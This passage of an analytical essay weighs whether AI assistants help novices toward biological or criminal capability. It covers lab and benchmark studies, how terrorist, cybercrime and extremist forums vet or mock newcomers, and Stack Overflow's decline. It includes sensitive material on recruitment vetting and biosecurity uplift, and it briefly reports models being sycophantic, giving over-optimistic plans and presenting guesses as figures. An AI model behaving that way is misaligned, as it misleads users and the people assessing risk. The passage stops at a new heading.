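People who stress tacit knowledge can read the trial as support, since written advice did not make up for a lack of practice. This reading assumes that the advice was excellent. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It used the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to examine the DNA assembly task closely. The task began with choosing materials and a method, which a person could do entirely at a computer.

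The original trial had recorded 56 people in the assistant group as requesting the right materials. Many of them had in fact requested several things, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The new count, based on each person's last attempt, looks like this:

| Stage of the task | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Had an assistant | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
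| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who went to the bench with a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That figure is probably too high, because people who chose well were probably also more careful at the bench. But it suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. These models also handle badly written questions better.

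Seventeen people still failed with the right materials and method, so a lack of practical skill mattered too. The cell-growing task depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find it hard, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Some tacit knowledge was apparently easier to pick up than they had assumed, perhaps because it is easier to learn from a video than from a written description.

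### Problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, found much larger effects in a study without laboratory work. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with AI models. Another 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience worked on longer coding problems, usually one each, with or without the models.

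Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a large increase of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures are odds ratios.

One of the eight sets was the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, on which, as mentioned earlier, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and 172 of them need images. For each question, Zhang and colleagues required people to pick every true statement from a list and gave no credit for partly correct answers. Novices scored 5 percent with the internet and 28 percent with AI, while experts scored 22 percent.

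That does not make a novice with an assistant a better virologist than the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues wanted the novices to have ample time. The test also leaves out openly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on the test, treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

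The assistants did not help on one set of problems, a long virology exercise in which participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Those without AI scored 0.58, and those with it scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the assistant would have been most useful for finding that paper. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable, but it fits the idea that an assistant partly replaces the person who tells a beginner what to read.

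The kind of work is the most likely explanation for why this study found so much more uplift than Active Site's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies used o3, Claude Opus 4 and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. Safeguards don't explain it either, since Active Site's participants gained little with the safety filters off, while participants in this study gained a lot under ordinary safeguards. About 90 percent of the participants in this study gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

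### Not knowing what to ask

Even in tests done at a computer, the best AI model working alone scored higher than novices using AI on most of the problem sets with suitable data. On one molecular biology test, for instance, AI alone scored 0.49, experts scored 0.33, and novices with AI scored 0.25. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, but they lacked the knowledge to do so. When participants with AI said they were 100 percent confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for those without AI. The assistant thus improved people's judgment of their own answers, but that judgment was still poor.

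Experts have some of the same trouble, though they catch more errors. In a September 2026 system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes specialists' tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a version without the public model's safeguards. The model gave over-optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles, but readily revised its answers when challenged. People who didn't know how to challenge it caught fewer errors and carried the rest forward. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Human teachers can mislead students too, but a good teacher notices when a student is asking the wrong question.

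Present models are not very good at deciding what to do next in a laboratory. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI systems the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked for the next step. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 41 percent of the criteria, which reflected what the laboratory had decided, and Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well. The models were usually good at interpreting earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert can supply such a hint without thinking, but a novice may not know one is needed. However, each system tried each task only once, and there may have been more than one sensible next step.

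### The newest models

AI now scores far higher than experts on tests of knowledge. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on Anthropic's version of the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts averaged 0.22. We can infer little from this about how many more novices would now succeed, because o3 had already beaten most experts on the test before Active Site's participants tried to use o3.

Tests with people suggest the models are most useful to those who already have training. The biologists who assessed Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it equal to a world-leading expert. In a separate 16-hour exercise, biologists paired with people skilled in using AI planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from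 those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had only five teams and no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much the model helped, but it suggests that a trained biologist can now get a good deal of another specialist's knowledge from a model.

Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether the model would significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make a dangerous weapon. It applies protections as though the model would. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded more definitely that Claude Fable 5, an earlier public model, could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". These are the company's judgments about what a model could do, and it has commercial reasons both to advertise its models' abilities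 and to play down their dangers.

Repeating Active Site's trial with current models and several hundred people would be the direct way to find out. The trial could usefully include some people with laboratory experience, because no comparable bench trial of experienced biologists seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

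Automation could narrow that difference by having machines do the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. After the model corrected its programming errors, the robot succeeded in all three attempts. But three runs of one routine procedure are a small sample, and somebody still had to provide the robot, the materials and the laboratory.

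## Suspicion: how clandestine groups test newcomers

The novices in these trials could ask an AI assistant almost anything without anyone wondering who they were. Clandestine groups are more suspicious of questions. In September 2009, a user of Ansar al-Mujahideen, a jihadist web forum, asked for so many explanations that its managers thought the questions were typical of an intelligence service. They cut off the user's access to the restricted sections and summoned the user to a chat room, where several of them could question the user and listen to the user's voice. Torres-Soriano (2014), in *The Hidden Face of Jihadist Internet Forum Management*, found the exchange among the forum's private messages.

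Sincere beginners and informers ask much the same questions. Answering may bring in a recruit or a customer if the asker is sincere, but it may send the answerer and their friends to prison if the asker is an informer. The asker runs a risk too, as the three men in Ohio did with a trainer who was working for the FBI, but know-how stays inside the group mainly because those who have it are afraid to answer.

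### The trust game

*The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) treats recruitment to a terrorist group as a game of trust between recruiter and recruit. The recruiter wants people who are willing to fight, loyal and careful. He can't observe these qualities, so he has to rely on outward signs, which an informer will try to display too. He needs a costly signal, a sign that a genuine recruit can give but an impostor finds hard to fake. A battle wound from Afghanistan is better evidence than praise for Osama bin Laden, which anyone can offer.

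The sign has to be harder for impostors to produce than for genuine recruits. A recruiter learns very little from an ordeal that is equally unpleasant for both. Which signs work also depends on the country. Familiarity with the weapons used in Afghanistan was good evidence in Saudi Arabia, which has no conscription and whose forces use American arms. It would be much weaker evidence in a country where every young man had done military service with similar weapons.

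Hegghammer expects recruiters to work in stages. They start with outreach, looking for people who might be willing to join. In the initial evaluation, they judge what they can from a first meeting. They then probe, steering the conversation so that the newcomer has to reveal more. The last stage is costly induction, in which the group asks the newcomer to do things that an impostor would probably avoid.

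### Recruiting for al-Qaeda in Saudi Arabia

Hegghammer applied this framework to al-Qaeda on the Arabian Peninsula, which operated in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006. No recruiter left an account of his methods, so Hegghammer worked from the group's magazines and films, its biographies of dead fighters, and Saudi press and television interviews with captured members. He collected 260 names and looked more closely at the 69 most active and best-known fighters.

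The group published a great deal online and its members took part in radical discussion forums, but Hegghammer found nobody it had recruited there. Its leaders apologised to people who offered to join over the internet and told them to form their own cells. One man became so frustrated at finding no collaborators that he carried out an attack alone. Recruiting in mosques soon became too dangerous as well. A preacher from the group toured Riyadh's smaller mosques in 2002, but stricter policing ended this after October.

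Recruiters turned to private lectures by radical clerics and to evenings in the homes of men who had fought in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Chechnya. These gatherings were out of the police's sight, but a guest could bring a friend the host had never met. An impostor would be outnumbered and might get hurt if caught lying.

Several obvious signs of trustworthiness turned out to be useless. A recruit had to be pious, but so many Saudis were pious that it proved little. Tribe was no help because the same tribes were well represented in the security services. Anyone could express radical opinions, and some of the loudest preachers went quiet when the fighting started in 2003. The group admitted few foreigners. The 260 names include no South Asians and only 12 Arabs from other countries, although these two populations made up about a quarter of the country's residents. Hegghammer thinks this was partly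 because a foreigner's background was harder to check and partly because of prejudice, so the group presumably shut out some people who were as trustworthy as those it let in.

The best sign that a recruit could be trusted was having fought abroad, which at least 38 of the 69 leading members had done. Fighting had used up their savings, hurt their job prospects and sometimes damaged their health, and after about 1993 they also risked arrest on their return. But most veterans had no scars, so recruiters had to get them talking. A real veteran knew the names of people and places that had never appeared in the news, and other veterans could check them. He also knew the weapons, and the hymns, poems and war stories that fighters shared in the camps. An impostor might learn some of this, but would struggle to get all of it right over an evening or two. A man who had never fought could still get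 in if a veteran vouched for him. The group noticed at least ten recruits because they were trying to reach the war in Iraq.

For induction, the group asked recruits to lend a car or telephone to a known militant, hide a militant in the family home, or steal. Hegghammer considers this test fairly reliable because most recruits expected the police to torture them if they were caught. I expect it was better at exposing half-hearted recruits than at exposing spies, since an informer with police protection has less to fear from incriminating himself than a sincere recruit does. The group's training camps, where recruits had to live full-time, were probably a better test. Trainers there could see who joined wholeheartedly in the singing and poetry, and who wept, which earned a man the honourable name of "weeper".

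As in Zazi's case, the evidence comes almost entirely from people whom al-Qaeda accepted. Veterans may have been so common among the members because recruiters trusted them, or because they were keener to fight or knew one another. The last two reasons explain less well why the group refused to recruit online. It turned down volunteers who wrote in, even though it used the internet for nearly everything else.

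### When is it worth answering?

Hegghammer gives no formula, but a simple one captures the recruiter's problem, and it applies equally to a bomb-maker deciding whether to answer a stranger. Let p be the probability that the asker is genuine, b the gain from helping a genuine asker, and c the loss from helping an informer. Answering brings an expected gain of p × b and an expected loss of (1 − p) × c, while silence brings neither. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

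p > c / (b + c)

Suppose b is 1 and c is 20, because a new recruit is useful but an informer could destroy the cell. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 0.952, so a careful member should refuse to answer even someone who is 95 percent likely to be genuine.

Suppose that half of all askers are genuine, and that the group looks for signs that 80 percent of genuine askers show and 20 percent of informers manage to fake. If the signs are independent, each one an asker shows multiplies the odds that they are genuine by four (0.8 divided by 0.2). The table also gives the figures for a group in which only one asker in five is genuine.

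| Signs shown | Chance genuine, if half of askers are | Chance genuine, if one in five is | Genuine askers who fail to show them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.941 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 59% |

When half the askers are genuine, two signs fall just short of the threshold, so the group requires three. This keeps out more than 99 percent of informers but also 49 percent of genuine askers. If informers become so common that only one asker in five is genuine, the group needs a fourth sign and turns away 59 percent of genuine askers.

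In the second case, genuine askers get fewer answers only because other people are lying. Police infiltration therefore strengthens the barrier even when the informers learn nothing useful. A false rumour of infiltration would have the same effect for as long as members believed it.

A patient group can turn away fewer genuine askers. If it looks for five signs and accepts anyone who shows at least four, it rejects only 26 percent of genuine askers. If half of all askers are genuine, someone who shows exactly four signs is still 98.5 percent likely to be genuine. But looking for more signs takes longer, so the group delays some people it would otherwise have refused, and impatient people may give up.

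Assuming that the signs are independent makes the group's test look more reliable than it is. Anyone who has spent a year among veterans, informer or not, will have picked up the names, the songs and the stories together, so three signs of this kind may be little better evidence than one.

### Jihadist forums under surveillance

If the rule is roughly right, groups should become more cautious as policing increases. Hegghammer's other study, *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, finds this pattern on Arabic-language forums between 2006 and 2011. Distrust was high, direct recruitment was rare, and trust declined as policing increased. By 2014 people were still using the forums, but mainly to share propaganda and argue about ideology, where c is small. The remaining trust between individuals came from reputation systems and a few fairly reliable signs, such as how much time someone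 had put in.

Hegghammer told an audience at Yale that distrust on the forums had grown "to the point of paranoia" in the late 2000s, according to Yale Daily News. He said that government agents had posed as jihadists and drawn radicals into plots that ended in their arrest, which alarmed everyone else. He recommended sowing distrust as a form of counterterrorism because it costs much less than tracking people one by one. Christopher Sullivan, a researcher in the audience, said that Hegghammer should compare these forums with other kinds to find out how much of the distrust came from surveillance and how much from dealing with strangers online. I think that is fair, because people who can't see or hear one another might be wary even if no police were watching.

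The private records of the Ansar al-Mujahideen forum show this wariness from day to day. In August 2010, Spanish police arrested its webmaster, Faisal Errai, a 26-year-old Moroccan living near Alicante. They searched his home and missed a memory card in his bedroom, but he later told them where it was. It held backups of the forum covering November 2008 to January 2010, including private messages between users.

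Before admitting new members, the managers searched the web for their email addresses and pseudonyms, looking for spies and journalists. They considered activating new accounts later to allow more time for checks. They deleted links to jihadist websites they didn't recognise, in case these were traps, and removed one user's post because it mentioned the country where he lived. Torres-Soriano concludes that such precautions slowed the arrival of new members and intimidated existing ones. The precautions also left the forum short of staff, and one overworked administrator complained that nobody would help because everyone was afraid of going to jail for uploading a video.

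Yet the same records also show that online recruitment continued despite this suspicion. Errai recruited people over the internet. Once satisfied that a candidate was credible, he gave him a route to Afghanistan, Chechnya or Somalia and contacts who could get him into an armed group. Torres-Soriano finds that a good record on the forums was enough to get someone into such groups. A Saudi recruiter, for example, found Errai through online chat rooms in 2007, and by June 2009 Errai was running the forum, with no combat experience and little religious education. He had, as he put it, spent five years at a computer screen in support of the cause.

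Errai also drank and used hashish every day. The Saudi recruiters would have counted that heavily against him, but nobody on the forum could see it. Errai didn't know who most of his helpers were either. One had such a good internet connection that Errai assumed he was somewhere in Europe, but he lived about 100 kilometres away.

So online recruitment is probably rare, but not impossible. Shukri's bomb-making course, on another forum, also attracted students who usually feared spies. Stathis Kalyvas, who directed the programme that hosted Hegghammer's talk, added that some people would never have come into contact with jihadist messages without the forums. A future attacker can make his first contact on a forum even if it is too dangerous a place to plan an attack.

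### How cybercriminals let strangers in

Cybercriminals face informers too, but they also have to worry about being cheated. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) draws on nearly 250 interviews with police, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries to explain how people who trust each other so little built an industry. He argues that their forums turned private judgments about trust into rules that everyone could use.

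The most important rule for newcomers is that existing members must vouch for them. Closed forums commonly require at least two sponsors, and some accept only sponsors who have belonged for years. Sponsors have a stake in the newcomer's honesty because, if he cheats someone, the forum may expel them or make them repay the victim.

Many forums also charge for entry. A fee of $100 may be enough to deter inexperienced youngsters, Lusthaus notes, and it stops some private security researchers because their employers forbid payments to criminals. It is unlikely to stop an undercover police officer. In the terms of the earlier examples, a fee removes casual seekers and does little against determined ones or against informers. (Hostility towards beginners filters people too, though it tests their persistence more than their honesty.)

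In escrow, a third party, often a senior member of the forum, holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive and takes a commission of around 3 to 5 percent. The buyer then has to trust only the third party, not the seller. Escrow lowers c, the loss from dealing with a cheat, and so lowers the threshold. If it cut c from 20 to 2 in the invented example, the threshold would drop from 0.952 to 0.667, and a single sign would be enough at even odds. Escrow helps only with fraud, though, because an informer can use it as easily as anyone else.

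Know-how is also awkward to sell, even with escrow. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, point out that a seller who explains how an attack works may give away what he is selling. If he explains nothing, he looks like a fraud. In July 2022 someone offered a forum a phone-hacking tool for at least $10 million and posted pictures of the manual as proof. Members wanted to see a large deposit first and remained unconvinced.

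Darkode, a forum that law enforcement shut down in 2015, left the best records of vetting. Applicants needed either an invitation from a sponsor or an interview, which the interviewer then posted for others to read. Ordinary members had two invitations each. Newcomers started at a level called "Fresh Fish" and needed further approval to see more. In their paper *Darkode*, Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2017) used a leaked copy of the forum to study 344 applications, in which people described their skills, their other memberships and what they had to sell.

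The forum Darkode accepted about 95 percent of the applicants whose results are known, but Lusthaus suggests that most of the selection had happened before anyone wrote an application. More than 90 percent of the applications named a sponsor, and the four administrators had issued 38 percent of the invitations themselves. The figures don't include people who never found a sponsor.

Darkode turned down few applicants. *Exploring the factors associated with rejection from a closed cybercrime community* (Holt and Dupont, 2018) found that members judged those applicants' involvement with hackers and criminal markets too risky. However, the administrators admitted a cybercriminal who called himself J.P. Morgan because he was well known, even though some members complained that this broke the rules.

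Campobasso and colleagues tested whether vetting is associated with serious crime. They searched 23 forums for 836 aliases of 480 people indicted for cybercrime between 2011 and 2021. In nine forums, they found at least one person evidently selling what had led to his arrest, and they called these forums successful. Half of the successful forums kept some sections for members who had passed vetting, compared with 21 percent of the others, and a third charged for registration, compared with 7 percent. The clearest difference was that the administrators of successful forums tended not to trade there, so they could settle disputes fairly.

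These numbers are small, and the researchers recorded the forums' rules in 2022 and 2023, after the arrests. The measure of success is also strange for a study of secrecy, because a forum that vetted people so well that no member was ever caught would count as unsuccessful.

### How vetting fails

Vetting often lets the wrong people through. Campobasso and colleagues got into one closed forum by passing a test of their technical knowledge and giving generic answers about commercial opportunities. They got into two others by paying no more than $100 each. They were academics with a modest budget, and a police force can afford much more.

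In the mid-2000s, an undercover FBI agent, Keith Mularski, joined DarkMarket, then perhaps the leading English-language cybercrime forum, and became one of its administrators. This put him partly in charge of the vetting meant to keep police out. Time spent on a forum is good evidence that a member is genuine only if impostors would find it hard to spare, and undercover agents are paid for their time. Vetting also can't protect a group from a genuine member who later agrees to help the police.

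After the arrests, Lusthaus reports, many experienced members left the large cybercrime forums for smaller, closer groups. Some worked with people they knew in person, so they could find a partner who cheated. This is what the rule predicts when p falls. The move made useful people harder to reach for beginners without connections, while experienced members kept working together.

The checks also failed to stop fraud. Darkode's archive contains 160 disputes, most commonly because a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. The median loss was only $300, and half the complaints came from users with the lowest status, "Guest". Newcomers had the least experience in choosing partners, and others had the least reason to treat them well.

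In open forums that test nobody, anyone can ask and anyone can answer, but a beginner has little way of telling which answers are good. Campobasso and colleagues describe how cheats can undercut honest sellers until the honest ones leave, leaving mostly aspiring criminals who sell one another old malware. Allodi, Ricaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Where is Dmitry going?*, looked for the safeguards that forums use in 543 groups and channels on Telegram, a messaging app, and found few, rarely advertised. They doubt that a newcomer could get advanced criminal tools there. They also found that sellers on established forums use Telegram to talk privately with customers, so an open channel may still be useful to someone with the right introduction.

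### When the answerer risks nothing

If c is zero, the threshold c / (b + c) is also zero, and any chance that the asker is genuine is enough. An AI assistant can't go to prison and has no comrades for an informer to identify. The 49 or 59 percent of genuine askers whom the invented group turned away could put their questions to an assistant, as could the foreigners whom the Saudi recruiters distrusted and the people who never found a sponsor for Darkode.

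The provider, the company that runs the assistant, does have something to lose, but it worries that the asker really is a criminal, not that the asker is only pretending to be one, as a clandestine group does. The provider's refusals and identity checks are therefore meant to stop the people the group would welcome. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, no provider sees the questions.

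These groups were guarding more than answers. The Saudi recruiters controlled places in a training camp, Errai had contacts who could get a man into Somalia, and Darkode's members had working malware and customers for it. Someone who wants comrades, introductions or stolen data still has to persuade a person to trust him.

AI may make that harder. Many of the signs recruiters rely on involve knowing what to say, which an informer can now rehearse with an assistant. Suppose this doubled the share of informers who could fake each sign, from 20 to 40 percent. At even odds, the invented group would then need five signs instead of three and would turn away 67 percent of genuine askers. Some of those people would give up. Others might act without the group, as al-Qaeda's leaders told their online volunteers to do, but they would now have an assistant to ask.

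## Ridicule and rank: making beginners earn an answer

Unlike vetting, which targets impostors, ridicule falls on sincere people who ask something that everyone else seems to know. Some people would rather stay ignorant than reveal their ignorance by asking. Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2018), in *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, measured this reluctance in an experiment. When needing information was a sign of low cognitive ability, people of low ability became 55 percent less likely to seek it. Shame held some of them back, particularly from asking people they were close to. Worry about what the other person would conclude had a larger effect, especially between people who were not close.

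Online communities add to this worry. In advice to new programmers, Kim Crayton describes people who answer a question with "Read the Freaking Manual". Hackers call someone who runs tools without understanding them a "script kiddie". Many forums display each member's rank, so everyone can see when a question comes from a beginner.

All this discourages naive questions. People who have studied first face less ridicule because they ask better questions, and stubborn people put up with it. Ridicule therefore selects for preparation and persistence, which are also useful to an attacker.

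### Trial by fire

*Suspicion and Selection* (David and Risius, 2025) compares how a white supremacist forum and an incel forum receive newcomers. Incels are men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and mostly blame women for it. Members of both forums are wary of infiltrators. The incels have some reason to be, since hostile Reddit users join their forums to copy posts and mock them.

A newcomer's name on the incel forum appears in grey until he has made 500 posts, and established members abuse him until then. A blog post on the research, David and Risius's *Between Suspicion and Selection*, describes a newcomer who feared being expelled from university for threatening remarks about women. Members responded with insults and calls for self-harm. Another newcomer attacked the police and got an emoji marking him as a suspected federal agent. Members were kinder to people who had done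 some research first. One newcomer's collection of "scientific proof" for incel beliefs was added to the must-read section.

Some members defend the hostility as protection. One said that without this "wringer" there would be "even more infiltration". He may be right, but people who simply enjoy abusing strangers would say the same, and nobody has counted how many infiltrators gave up because of the hostility.

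A long probation magnifies small differences in persistence. Suppose a thick-skinned newcomer has a 0.1 percent chance of quitting at each post, and a more sensitive one has a 0.5 percent chance. After 500 posts, 61 percent of the thick-skinned newcomers remain, but only 8 percent of the sensitive ones.

The white supremacist forum asks newcomers to introduce themselves and explain why they have come. Members tell them to "read, read, read", and exclude anyone they don't consider white. They kept out a man who described himself as an ethnic Albanian even after he posted a photograph of himself. But they generally welcome people who pass, and occasionally tutor them. David and Risius attribute the difference between the forums to their aims. The white supremacists want as many recruits as possible, while the incels want a refuge and can tolerate losing some genuine incels. That is plausible,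 but comparing two forums can't rule out other explanations.

Hostility can also hinder teaching. In *Fascist Aspirants*, Lee and Knott studied 354 introductions that newcomers posted on Fascist Forge, a far-right forum that closed in early 2020. About half wanted to learn more about fascism, while only 25 were keen to teach. Senior members mocked newcomers, quizzed them on set texts and sent many away to read more. Those who got through could take a 26-question exam, which most candidates passed. One senior member argued that the mockery would educate newcomers "by default", and some did learn how to behave by watching others get it wrong. But Lee and Knott found no mentoring in the public parts of the forum, and after a relaunch in 2019 some members thought the forum was too exclusive to become a meaningful community.

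Users of violent far-right forums stop posting sooner than users of other far-right forums, according to VOX-Pol's *Examining the Developmental Pathways of Online Posting Behavior*. Ridicule may be one reason, but fear of arrest or boredom could also explain it.

Users of these forums mostly teach ideology, and a newcomer can often get a practical manual more easily than a civil reply. GNET's *Extremist Chan Culture* (2024) describes anonymous message boards where users post gore and slurs, partly to put off outsiders, and relentlessly mock anyone who breaks the unwritten rules. Some of these boards also store instructions for attacks and weapons. A newcomer who can't stand the mockery can still download a manual and take his questions to an AI assistant.

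### What happened to Stack Overflow

Much better numbers exist for Stack Overflow, a lawful question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008. The company admitted on its blog that too many people found the site "a hostile or elitist place", especially newer coders, women and people of color (Stack Overflow, 2018). Users voted questions down without saying why and called people lazy for not speaking fluent English. They also scolded people who answered bad questions for encouraging them, which probably made some willing teachers hesitate.

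One argument for being strict is that someone whose question is closed as a duplicate learns to search first and to write more clearly next time (Skeet 2018, *Stack Overflow Culture*). Skeet concedes that the asker may instead decide that the moderators only care about power.

How often beginners had a bad experience depends on the measure. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research in which 49 percent of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies* (2022) reaches a milder conclusion, partly because 72 percent of newcomers' answers were accepted. But newcomers who can answer other people's questions need little protection.

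Then ChatGPT arrived. The site received 108,563 questions in November 2022, the month of its release, according to Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*. PPC Land gives 3,314 for December 2025. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort a sample of questions about the Python programming language by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. Applying those shares to the whole site gives a rough idea of what disappeared:

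| Questions | November 2022 | December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 36,000 | about 220 | 99% |
| Intermediate | about 58,000 | about 1,200 | 98% |
| Advanced | about 16,000 | about 1,800 | 89% |
| All | 108,563 | 3,314 | 97% |

Beginners' questions fell the most, which fits the idea that beginners were escaping ridicule. But advanced questions also fell by almost nine-tenths, although the people asking them had less reason to fear looking stupid. Han and colleagues also found that the shift away from easy questions was clear only in common topics, where AI models had plenty of material to learn from. Beginners with unusual questions presumably disliked being mocked just as much, but they seem to have stayed because the assistants of the time, however kind, could not help them.

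Assistants did not cause the whole decline either. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions had peaked long before ChatGPT, and that a moderators' strike in 2023 and new rules on AI content make the later figures harder to interpret. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) present the strongest challenge in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the six months from December 2022, posts to the advice communities rose 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

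Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT's release and found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because trends in different communities were already diverging. For example, posts to groups for idle curiosity fell 18 percent after the release, but they had already been falling at about that rate. This is a serious problem for studies that found declines of 10 or 25 percent. It can't explain most of the fall in questions on Stack Overflow, since a decline of 18 percent a year would remove only about 45 percent of them in three years.

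Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025) summarises research by Burtch, Lee and Chen, who found no decline in Reddit's programming communities either and suggested that social ties had protected them. If so, people left the site they used only for answers and stayed on the one where they also liked the company. That fits the idea that manners matter, but the two sites differ in many other ways.

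Once people who ask questions leave a site, people who answer them may become harder to find. On a sister site for developers who work with Ethereum, a blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours to 12.83, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The most experienced users had started to leave before ChatGPT was released.

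People also turn askers away by sending them to AI assistants. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), 13 of 17 students said AI tools now often came between them and the classmates they asked for help. One said that anyone who admits to struggling is likely to hear "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead". This resembles telling beginners to read the manual, except that an assistant can answer their questions. Some students also feared that others would think them lazy or stupid for using AI, so they used it in private.

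### Asking when nobody is judging

David Malan, who teaches computer science at Harvard, introduced an AI tutor to his students. They praised its "infinite amount of patience" and felt that no question was too dumb for it, according to Axios' *What chatbot mentors can't give you*. Tangermann's *Stack Underflow* quotes a similar explanation for Stack Overflow's collapse, that people were glad to have "a tool that didn't tell them their questions were stupid".

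Experiments on whether people open up more to machines give mixed results. The Decision Lab's *Why do human-like AI chats make us overshare and obey?* describes one in which people talked more willingly about mental health symptoms if they believed a virtual interviewer was automated. Humans were controlling it, so the difference came from what people believed. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) cites a study by Pickard and colleagues in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a disembodied voice than to a human interviewer or an AI character with a body. But Dolan's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (2025) reports that people revealed more, and felt better supported, when they thought the chatbot was a person.

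Many people don't seem to care whether they confide in a chatbot or a person. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 participants said they would find some topics easier to disclose to a chatbot, six preferred a human and 44 saw no great difference. Five of the 15 people interviewed by a bot for *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) felt freer because nobody was watching, but some participants gave shallower answers for the same reason.

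These studies are about confiding, and people who confide often want sympathy, which is worth more from a human. Someone who wants to know why a procedure failed needs only a correct answer, so it should matter less to him whether a human gives it. The Chandrasekhar experiment is therefore probably a better guide, because it measured people seeking information. If removing judgement brought back everyone whom stigma had kept from asking, 45 askers would become 100, a little more than double. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the 33-fold increase in the first worked example, which also removed the vetting and the need for a teacher.

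It may be too high for dangerous subjects, where the asker has more to fear than looking stupid. Some of the people who preferred a human in the survey worried about what would happen to their data, and someone planning a crime has better reason to worry about that.

### Nobody to say no

A forum member who calls a beginner's plan ridiculous may be right, and the beginner may drop it. On Fascist Forge, members suspected that anyone who spoke openly about lethal violence was a federal agent, so even a sincere would-be attacker got little encouragement in public.

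AI assistants tend to make the opposite mistake and agree with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Axios reports that Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University, who led a 2024 study of chatbots, told an interviewer that people were "getting the answers they want to hear". The over-optimistic plans that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave Anthropic's testers are a related problem.

Whether a flattering assistant makes a would-be attacker more dangerous depends on what he would have done after being told no. Suppose 100 people have a plan that can't work, and scorn would make 60 of them give up, leave 30 carrying on regardless and lead 10 to find a better plan. A flattering assistant keeps all 100 on the bad plan. More people are then trying, and some may hurt themselves or a bystander, but the 10 who would have become most dangerous are also wasting their time, at least until they notice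 the plan can't work.

An assistant that is both patient and frank could be worse. It points out the flaw in a plan without humiliating anyone, so of 100 people, perhaps only 40 would give up and 60 would look for something better. José Padilla's superiors in al-Qaeda treated him this way. Rejecting a plan protects the public only if the person doesn't also hear of an alternative. Making assistants less sycophantic is good for nearly all users, but it would also make them better teachers for the few who mean harm.

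### The people ridicule drives away

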